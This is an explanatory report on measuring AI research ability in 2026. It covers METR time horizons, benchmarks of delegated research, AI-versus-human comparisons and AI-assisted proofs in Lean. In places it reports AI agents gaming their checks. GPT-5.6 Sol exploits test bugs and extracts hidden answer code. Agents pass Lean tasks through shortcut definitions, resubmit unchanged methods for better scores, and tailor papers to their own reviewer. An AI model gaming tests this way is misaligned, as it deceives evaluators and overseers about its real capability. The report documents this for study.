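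METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person. It pays people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Where it has no successful time, a researcher estimates one. An AI agent then tries each task several times, usually six to eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The last step, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, is to fit a curve to the passes and failures:

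p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^β has to be one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

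Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data to give Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply a slope, β, of about 0.6. At that slope, making a task ten times shorter quadruples the odds of success, from even at 12 hours to four to one at roughly 1.2 hours.

The curve is this flat because length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve further. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's result as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.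 The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, so this headline number evidently depends a good deal on the shape of the curve.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long humans take to do them, though people often mistake it for the length of time a system can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

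A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a manager can hand over 12-hour jobs. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the method's main authors points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are costly or hard to spot. Much medical research fits this description. METR has no 99% horizon for any model, and the author estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

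### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and METR began to run out of tasks long enough to measure it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. To estimate the 50% point well, METR needs both tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Without both, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

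The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other 26. By its analysis, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A few tasks can also change a result substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

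METR (2026) ran into another difficulty in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the tests, or used strategies that the tasks forbade, more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

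### From 16 hours to a year-long project

A one-year project for one full-time person takes about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. METR measures a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so the time needed for seven doublings depends on which period is used. The table uses round values of seven and four months per doubling. It also starts from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR published in May 2026, which is a little over nine doublings from 2,000 hours.

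| Starting point (May 2026) | Doublings needed | At one every four months | At one every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 7 | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

A three-month study of 500 hours would come two doublings earlier. Even if the doubling time lengthened to two years, several times longer than any METR has measured, the 80% horizon would still reach 2,000 hours in about 2045. On this evidence, year-long software projects would stay out of reach for the next twenty years only if the trend almost stopped or the horizon showed less about AI's abilities than it seems to.

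Growth in time horizons may well slow down. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace since 2024 came with a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once this training takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget, developers can't keep multiplying its share, so the author expects slower growth from 2026 or 2027. Others expect growth to speed up at some point, because a system that could do any task would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. According to METR's January note, varying only this acceleration in the AI Futures Project's model moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

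An error in the starting value matters less. If the true horizon in May was 8 hours rather than 16, every date in the first row would be only one doubling time later.

It is harder to say what a horizon of 2,000 hours would mean. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, while most projects that last for months involve other people. In METR's note, the author asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. He says there is no right answer, since no task in the set involves any back-and-forth with a human. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a system takes over. The system might need half as many interventions, but each could take longer because the failures would be more complicated. The table can therefore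 help estimate when a delegated researcher might be able to do the software work of a long project, but it is little help in estimating when one could do the rest.

### Outside software

The dates also apply only to software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method, with less robust data, to other areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. If both kinds of work improve equally fast, at the rates in the table, these screen-based tasks will lag behind software by five to seven doublings, or roughly two to four years.

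The best figure for physical work comes from a household task rather than research. METR's note puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. There seems to be no series of scores for handling laboratory equipment comparable to those for code, and every research benchmark discussed here uses only computers. This limitation doesn't affect theoretical and computational fields, but in chemistry or biology a system would need people or purpose-built machines to do the bench work, whatever its time horizon.

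### Open problems from working scientists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested delegated research more directly. They asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-up work to their own papers and to say what a successful follow-up would have to contain. The resulting 15 problems covered fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science, and about half were exploratory. In one exploratory problem, the agent had to find how much hardware noise a certain quantum method can tolerate before its output fails, which meant working out which experiment would answer the question.

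Nine agents attempted all 15. Each received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction and the full list of requirements, and had to return a new paper with its own code and logs. The agents had no time limit, and if one stopped early, the researchers restarted it in the same workspace, for up to five rounds.

A submission was valid if it was honest, with every claim traceable to work the agent had done; complete, with all the required files; and good enough to meet the scientist's standard. GPT-6 Astra, also one of the nine contestants, graded every submission four times against detailed checklists.

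None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed the honesty condition. GPT-6 Astra passed that condition on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it.

The strict pass mark exaggerates the failure somewhat. A single missed item failed a condition, and 128 submissions lacked some required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. The graders faulted 83 submissions for missing the scientific targets, but did not fault the other 52 on that count. With a pass mark of 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra would have met the scientists' bar on 4 of its 15 papers. Nobody knows how many good human papers would satisfy every item. Still, the scientists had supplied the question and spelled out the requirements in advance, which is more help than most doctoral students get.

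The results also include the closest thing to a current measurement of how well agents handle literature work. Submissions failed the requirements on literature and originality in 29 of 90 cases for the six proprietary agents and in 34 of 45 for the three open-weight agents, whose models anyone can download.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its schedule included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the same faulty schedule. The program reported all 41 runs complete, even though four planned experiments had never taken place. A person who checked the work against the original plan would have caught this in minutes.

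In 34 runs the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement and carried on anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method did worse than the older one on all three new materials it tried. It reported this openly but wrote up the paper instead of looking for a better method. A given agent did no better on the papers it worked on for longer. Difficulty recognising unsound or insufficient work therefore looks like a weakness separate from the length of task an agent can handle.

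### Research judgement

The agents in that study were given their questions. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested the earlier judgement of what a field should work on next. It used 500 tasks about four areas of AI research. Each task set a cutoff date in the past, mostly three or six months before the end of the test period, and supplied papers published up to then. A system might have to pick the research direction most likely to gain momentum, name the bottleneck holding an area back, rank the options for a team planning its next project, or choose the right conference for a paper.

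The right answers came from later papers. For example, a system scored well if it picked a direction that grew quickly after the cutoff date, and it could also get credit for picking a closely related one. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.6 scored between 0.59 and 0.63 without search tools. Tian and colleagues then built each model into three research agents that could search the earlier papers. The best agent for each model scored only 0.64 to 0.66.

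The agents' answers improved more in how persuasive they seemed. GPT-5.2's persuasiveness score, estimated by a statistical model trained on human ratings, rose from 0.69 to about 0.75. An agent could cite relevant papers and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. One agent built on Qwen3 scored 0.89 for the link between its evidence and its decision, but 0.20 for the decision itself. It ranked the evaluation of robots and other embodied systems last because the tools were immature, while the reference answer treated the immature tools as the most important problem to fix. Adding a check between evidence and decision raised the average agreement score by 0.03.

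ForeSci defines good judgement as agreement with what researchers did over the next few months. That is a reasonable test of whether a system understands a field, but it favours conventional choices. A scientist who spent ten years on an idea everyone else had dropped, and turned out to be right, would score badly.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, avoided this problem by running the experiments. In October 2026, six models received seven recent papers on language processing, with their code. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result, gave the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked. Two models judged beforehand whether each idea was new, and three judged afterwards whether the experiment was valid and how valuable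 it was.

The judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals (47%) sound, valuable and new. But 44% of all the proposals also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the paper alone, and only 5% opened a new direction. Only 73 (18%) met all three of the judges' criteria and also went beyond the original paper in a way the reviewers thought few researchers would have listed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came up with most of the non-obvious ideas.

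The models were worse at telling which of their ideas were good. A model's top choice matched the experiment the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

Kanke scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The agents averaged 0.192, and forecasts based only on the overall pass rate scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments, so the agent's reading and searching had given it no measurable advantage.

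AI models gave all the verdicts in rTaste, and two of the three that judged validity and value were also among the models being tested. Kanke cites another benchmark, SoundnessBench, in which models that assessed research proposals were strongly biased towards approval. No human researchers took part in rTaste, so its results don't show whether they would have chosen better, and a first choice that is right 38% of the time might be quite good.

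Both tests cover AI research and involve quick decisions. Neither required a model to decide whether to commit months of work to an idea or abandon one halfway, the decisions where an independent researcher's judgement matters most. Each test has also been run only once, so the results can't confirm or refute the AI Futures Project's straight-line extrapolation of "research taste" to 2027.

### Whether scores overstate readiness

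Most of the impressive numbers come from tasks that a program can score, and they probably overstate what the models can do. Developers can train a model on any such task by rewarding it each time the program reports a success. METR says in its January note that a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overstating real performance, and that this is hard to achieve. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone assesses the whole piece of work instead of only checking whether it passes the automatic tests. Most of what matters in open-ended research, such as whether a comparison was fair, has no automatic test.

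Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that later models have often overcome such limits within months. *Into the Unknown* offers some support for this. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the honesty condition on none of its papers and the later Opus 5.5 passed on 4, while OpenAI's count rose from 6 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 with GPT-6 Astra. Building a better system around an existing model can also overcome a limit.

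The reply is a strong argument against treating PRBench or NatureBench as a limit on what models will be able to do, but it is weaker as a forecast because of how people choose benchmarks. METR explains in its note that developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years, since a test that every model fails for ten years is of little use. The limitations that benchmarks measure are therefore the ones models are most likely to overcome soon. It is much harder to build a benchmark for committing to a question for a year and knowing when to give it up, and nobody has yet measured a trend in that ability.

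## Tests that compare AI systems with human researchers

A benchmark score measures how often a system reaches a known answer. Anyone deciding whether to give an AI system a whole project also needs to know how its work compares with what human researchers would produce. Since 2024, several groups, nearly all in machine learning, have tried to make this comparison. Their verdicts on the AI systems' work range from outright rejection to parity with papers from the best conferences.

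### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, the person and the system would get the same question and similar resources. Reviewers would not know which had written each paper, and every result would count, including failures.

It is hard to give AI systems and human researchers similar resources for a test. A human team may think about a question for months, while a group of agents can try 150 methods in two days, so "similar resources" could mean equal time, equal money or an equal number of attempts. Selective reporting is also a problem because machine-written papers are easy to produce. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many of them for blind review and announce only the acceptances.

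Some of those acceptances would be due to luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and if NeurIPS had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it had accepted. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality, whether an AI system or a person wrote it.

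### Open questions from two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent without using blind review. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made them public, and gave the agent the central question of each paper. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answers, and the teams, who had spent months on the same questions, could judge its work.

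One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then graded each paper from 1 to 6. They gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

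The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers, and people had to fix only one software bug. In a survey beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

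But the agents gave up on those hypotheses after a few small tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration on the personality question but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to the detector, dismissed them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap".

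The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and their own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims. This looks like a failure of research judgement, since they had the time and technical skill to start again and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

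Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it still made no new contribution, so the failure was not limited to one model, at least on this question.

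The test was not fair in every respect. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own answers to the question. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. The human teams also had far more time and computing power, though more time would probably not have changed the result, since the agents left much of their budget unused.

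### Improvements on 86 published methods

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues at Google, 2026) reported almost the opposite result. The system starts from a published paper and its code. It lists the weaknesses of the paper's method, proposes ways to fix them and ranks the proposals by novelty. It tries the top ones on a small part of the paper's data, drops those that do clearly worse than the original method, and runs the promising ones on the full data. Later rounds build on the successes and the failures. The system then removes parts of the winning method one at a time to see which matter, writes a paper, and revises it in response to an AI reviewer.

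Nam and colleagues ran ScientistTwo on 107 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and it beat the published method on 86. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. Nine experienced human reviewers then compared 33 of the system's papers with accepted papers by humans. On a scale where 3 means equal quality, they gave the system's papers 3.0 overall, 2.9 for the soundness of the method and 3.5 for the choice of benchmarks and methods to compare against.

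The choice of model can't explain the contrast with Kirgis and colleagues' results. Both groups used Claude Opus 4.8, although ScientistTwo also used Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Money can't explain it either, since a ScientistTwo paper cost about $3,800 on average and took two to three days.

A better explanation is that ScientistTwo had a score to work towards. People had already found a method that worked, chosen the datasets and decided how to measure success. After every experiment, the system could compare its result with the published one and discard an idea that fell short. The agents in the other study had to decide what would count as an answer, and they failed at this. ScientistTwo's task was also easier than the original researchers' because it started from their finished solution. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same papers and the same $3,800 and see how many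 of the 107 methods they could improve.

The evaluation may also explain some of the contrast, since the people who built the system also ran the evaluation. Nam and colleagues don't say in their main text whether the nine reviewers knew which papers came from a machine. The reviewers saw only papers from successful runs, and 5 of the 38 NeurIPS problems had produced none.

Most of the other evidence for the papers' quality comes from two AI reviewers. ScholarPeer accepted 92% of the papers, but it was part of the system, which had revised them to satisfy it. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used to develop the system, accepted 72%. However, Kirgis and colleagues' agents used the same Stanford tool, and it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

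There is also a sign that ScientistTwo learned to tailor papers to suit its own reviewer, ScholarPeer. In a test on 49 papers, a second round of revisions raised the number ScholarPeer accepted from 39 to 46, while the number the Stanford tool accepted fell from 36 to 34.

The gains look more solid than the reviews. Nam and colleagues audited 49 of the papers and reproduced all the reported scores by rerunning the code. ScientistTwo is therefore good evidence that a system can improve a method when it has a reliable measure of success, but much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of the work required for a conference paper.

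### The AI Scientist and blind review

Blind reviewers have judged very few machine-written papers. The best-known case involves the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the first version, which proposed an idea, criticised and revised it, ran experiments, wrote a paper and passed it to an automated reviewer. This version often failed to run its experiments properly and sometimes invented things in the write-up.

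The second version of Sakana's system no longer needed a code template, and it organised its experiments as a tree. Each experiment could lead to several variations, and the system followed up the most promising branch first. Sakana's team submitted three of the system's papers for double-blind review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

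The reviewers could not favour or penalise the system's papers for being machine-written, so this was the fairest review among the tests discussed here. But workshops accept less finished work than the main conference, three papers are a very small sample, and no human team worked on the same questions. The result is also hard to interpret because the system chose its own topics. Lee and colleagues note that a weak paper from such a system may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. Intology says its system Zochi got a paper into the main programme of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer its reviewers.

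Later developers have mostly relied on AI reviewers, which can grade hundreds of papers. *FARS* (2026) uses one such reviewer to compare papers from seven automated systems, including both versions of the AI Scientist. The FARS system averaged 5.0 over 165 papers and the other six together averaged 2.7, but only 1.8% of FARS's papers reached the acceptance mark of 6. Its developers also used a human panel, which read only FARS's papers.

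Part of the case for AI reviewers is that human reviewers agree poorly with each other. Sakana's team tested its automated reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. Its scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while the scores of two individual human reviewers correlated at 0.14 with each other. Both figures are low, and the comparison gives the automated reviewer an advantage, because an average of several people's scores is less erratic than one person's score and so easier to match.

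AI reviewers are also easier to fool than that result suggests. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites one experiment in which fabricated papers got scores good enough for acceptance, and another in which rewording a paper changed its score although the content stayed the same. In *MLReplicate* (2026), human experts reviewed ten machine-written papers that an automated pipeline had accepted and were markedly more critical. They knew that machines had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Even so, a good score from an AI reviewer is weak evidence that experts would accept the work.

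### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Tests with a numerical score don't need reviewers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used such a score to compare AI agents with people on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (abandoning a true answer to agree with the user).

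For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small language model. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. The agents repeated this process for up to two days.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of its scores on three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero overall. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

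The 28 human researchers had an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Model use costs about $4 per agent per hour, so running five agents for that long would cost roughly $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

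Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers never saw any results. An agent could test an idea, see that it had failed on one benchmark and fix it. The researchers handed in one untested proposal, and few scientists would expect their first attempt to work that way. For three of the seven behaviours, every human idea scored zero or failed the check on general abilities.

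The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the methods' true level. With four methods, about the number of human ideas for each behaviour, it would be only about one standard deviation above. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score.

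The agents clearly found methods that work. Noise can't explain the whole result, because their top method also beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. It is still unknown how the agents would compare with people who had two days, a processor and the chance to try again.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction helps. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that who picks the starting point matters little on a problem with a quick and reliable score. The result doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because all the agents had read the same literature, which people wrote.

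### Whether AI ideas are narrower than human ones

Choosing a research direction is different when no score can correct a bad choice. Earlier studies mostly measured how new single ideas looked, and ideas from AI often looked new. But Lee and colleagues cite work by Si and others in which most of this apparent novelty disappeared once someone carried the ideas out. An idea can seem original because other researchers were put off by an obstacle that its proposer hasn't met yet.

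Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked at whole collections of ideas. They combined five ways of organising an agent, including the AI Scientist's, with five language models, and generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each run started from five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Most agents could search for more papers, but only those available by the time the five had been published, and the agents were instructed to be novel.

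Tang and Yang compared the ideas using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The distance between two lists measures how far apart their subjects are.

| Measure | Human comparison | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | An equal number of the starting papers | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | Later papers that cite at least one of them | 0.322 | 0.410 |
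| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | The same kind of later papers | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were more similar to one another than human papers were in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics, and they were closer to their starting point in all 12. They also resembled human papers that were cited less than the follow-up work.

The second measure probably exaggerates the difference. A later paper may mention one of the five in passing and be about something else, whereas the agents had to start from all five. The human ideas also come from many different authors, and only those that led to a paper are counted. But science does draw on many people, and a large share of them may soon be asking the same few models for ideas.

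Switching to a different model would not help much, since ideas from different models were still closer together (0.570) than human papers were. GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the study, produced the narrowest set of ideas. Telling agents to be bolder did not solve the problem either. Agent Laboratory is instructed to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were almost as far from the starting papers as people's were, but they departed from the literature in much the same direction each time and were more alike than those of any other design.

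None of these models is as recent as GPT-6 Astra, one of the two more original models in Kanke's test, so the gap may be smaller now. Anthropic's agents used the same basic approach in 98% of their methods against sycophancy, but how widely they explored did not correlate with how well they did. Such narrowness is tolerable in work that aims to improve a score on a known problem, but it would be more damaging in a field that depends on trying ideas nobody else has thought of.

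### The levels of role that these tests support

No study so far meets all the conditions for a fair comparison.

| Test | Same question | Similar resources | Reviewers unaware of the author | Every output counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Yes | No, days against months | No | Yes, for the main runs |
| Nam and colleagues | No, the system began with the human solution | No human group did the task | Not stated | No, reviewers saw only successes |
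| AI Scientist, second version | No human counterpart | No human counterpart | Yes | Only the three submitted papers |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No, people could not test their ideas | Automatic scoring | No, best of about 150 |
| Tang and Yang | Same research areas | No | Automatic scoring | Yes for AI, only published work for people |

In machine learning, the case for AI as a task assistant no longer depends on a perfect comparison with human researchers, because agents did days of engineering almost without help, even for the papers that were rejected.

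Agents can already do the delegated researcher's job of taking a problem, choosing the steps and returning a method that works when the project comes with a score. ScientistTwo and Anthropic's agents both did this repeatedly. On projects without a score, the agents of mid-2026 failed even with generous budgets. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies can be scored. If most of it consists of improving known scores, those companies could delegate much of it before agents acquire better judgement. Few questions in history or clinical medicine have a score that a program can check within half an hour, so success in machine learning is a poor guide to how agents will do in those fields.

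The evidence is weakest for AI as an independent researcher. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a system chose its own questions and wrote five papers, which two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed twice. On a scale of 1 to 5, Gemini 4 Argon rated the papers 4.4 for correctness and 3.0 for novelty, while Muse Wonder rated them 3.8 and 2.2. Neither model clearly recommended any paper for a main conference, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

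## Results credited to AI in mathematics and theoretical science

Pure mathematics is the most favourable field for AI research. Agents in machine learning did best when a program could score each attempt, and mathematicians have a stricter check in proof assistants, which reject a whole proof if a single step fails. A wrong attempt uses only computing time, because nobody has to read it. Pure mathematics also needs no patients or laboratory equipment, so thousands of agents can try and fail at once.

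Some results are easy to check even without a proof assistant. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture held that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Finding a counterexample may take an enormous search, but a mathematician can check one with ordinary algebra software by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

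### What a proof assistant checks

Most of the results below rely on Lean, a proof assistant. A person or a model states a theorem in Lean's language and writes out the proof. A program called the kernel, kept small so that people can audit it, then checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. New proofs can build on Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of definitions and theorems that have already passed this check.

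Formalising a proof, which means turning it into code that a computer can check, used to take a lot of work. Gusev and Bernal Neira give the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Referees worked on its proof for years without being able to certify it, and formalising it took more than another decade. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the well-known mathematician Terence Tao relied on a team of volunteers to formalise one of his proofs in Lean. In 2026, AI systems formalised two research-level proofs in hours to days.

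A proof that passes a proof assistant's kernel and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checking software is faulty. Readers therefore don't have to trust the model that wrote it, which makes mathematics the easiest field in which to rely on an AI's work without redoing it.

But Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author claims. Suppose an agent has to prove that every "stable" bridge design survives a certain load, and it defines "stable" so that no design qualifies. The theorem is then true because there are no stable designs that could fail, and Lean accepts it. Human reviewers caught a similar error in a formalisation of kinetic theory, the physics of moving particles. One statement referred to a class of test functions whose only member was the function that is zero everywhere.

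Such shortcuts are common in proofs by AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of research agents from 2026 that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because those proofs used a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result. The placeholder is easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, but that list doesn't show bad definitions. To catch those, someone has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the intended claim, which is much less work than reading the proof but still takes expertise.

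Both audits cover particular models on particular tasks, so they don't give a general error rate for machine-written proofs. They do show that readers need to know more about a proof than that it was checked in Lean.

### Anthropic's result on the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The points where the function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers, have a real part of ½ and so lie on one vertical line, called the critical line.

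Nobody could prove this for all the zeros, so mathematicians tried to prove it for as large a share as possible. By 2020 they had proved it for about 42%, or about 41% counting only simple (non-repeated) zeros. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised both figures to more than 66%.

According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, a staff member with no mathematical training asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. The model produced more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents (agents that another agent starts). Together they wrote about 31 million tokens, or more than 20 million words. Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi* adds that the run took about a day and a half, and that some agents developed ideas and drafted the paper while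 others checked the arguments.

People did most of their work afterwards. Mathematicians, initially from Anthropic, read and condensed the argument, and reviewers focused on specific gaps. The proof then passed Lean's check. Later, an independent proof by a different method gave the same bounds. This is reassuring in a way that a second run of Lean would not be, because the later proof doesn't depend on the first team's definitions.

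This is delegated research, in which a person supplied the question and the system chose the approach and returned a partial result that experts could use. However, the claim that people contributed little during the run comes from Anthropic, and no proof checker can verify it.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The record stood for about three months, until 20 November 2026, when Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper.

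The people who maintain Lean and its library certified the result a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They required four things:

- The formal statement had to be right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code had to compile without errors, and dozens of people reported that it did.
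- The theorem at the end of the code had to be the same as Mathlib's statement, which two independent comparison tools confirmed.
- The raw proof had to pass several checkers, including Lean's kernel and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

The first and third conditions address the shortcut by which 34 of 71 tasks passed, because a definition can't be tailored to a proof if other people wrote it beforehand. The fourth addresses faults in the checking software. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks also ran on an exported copy, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

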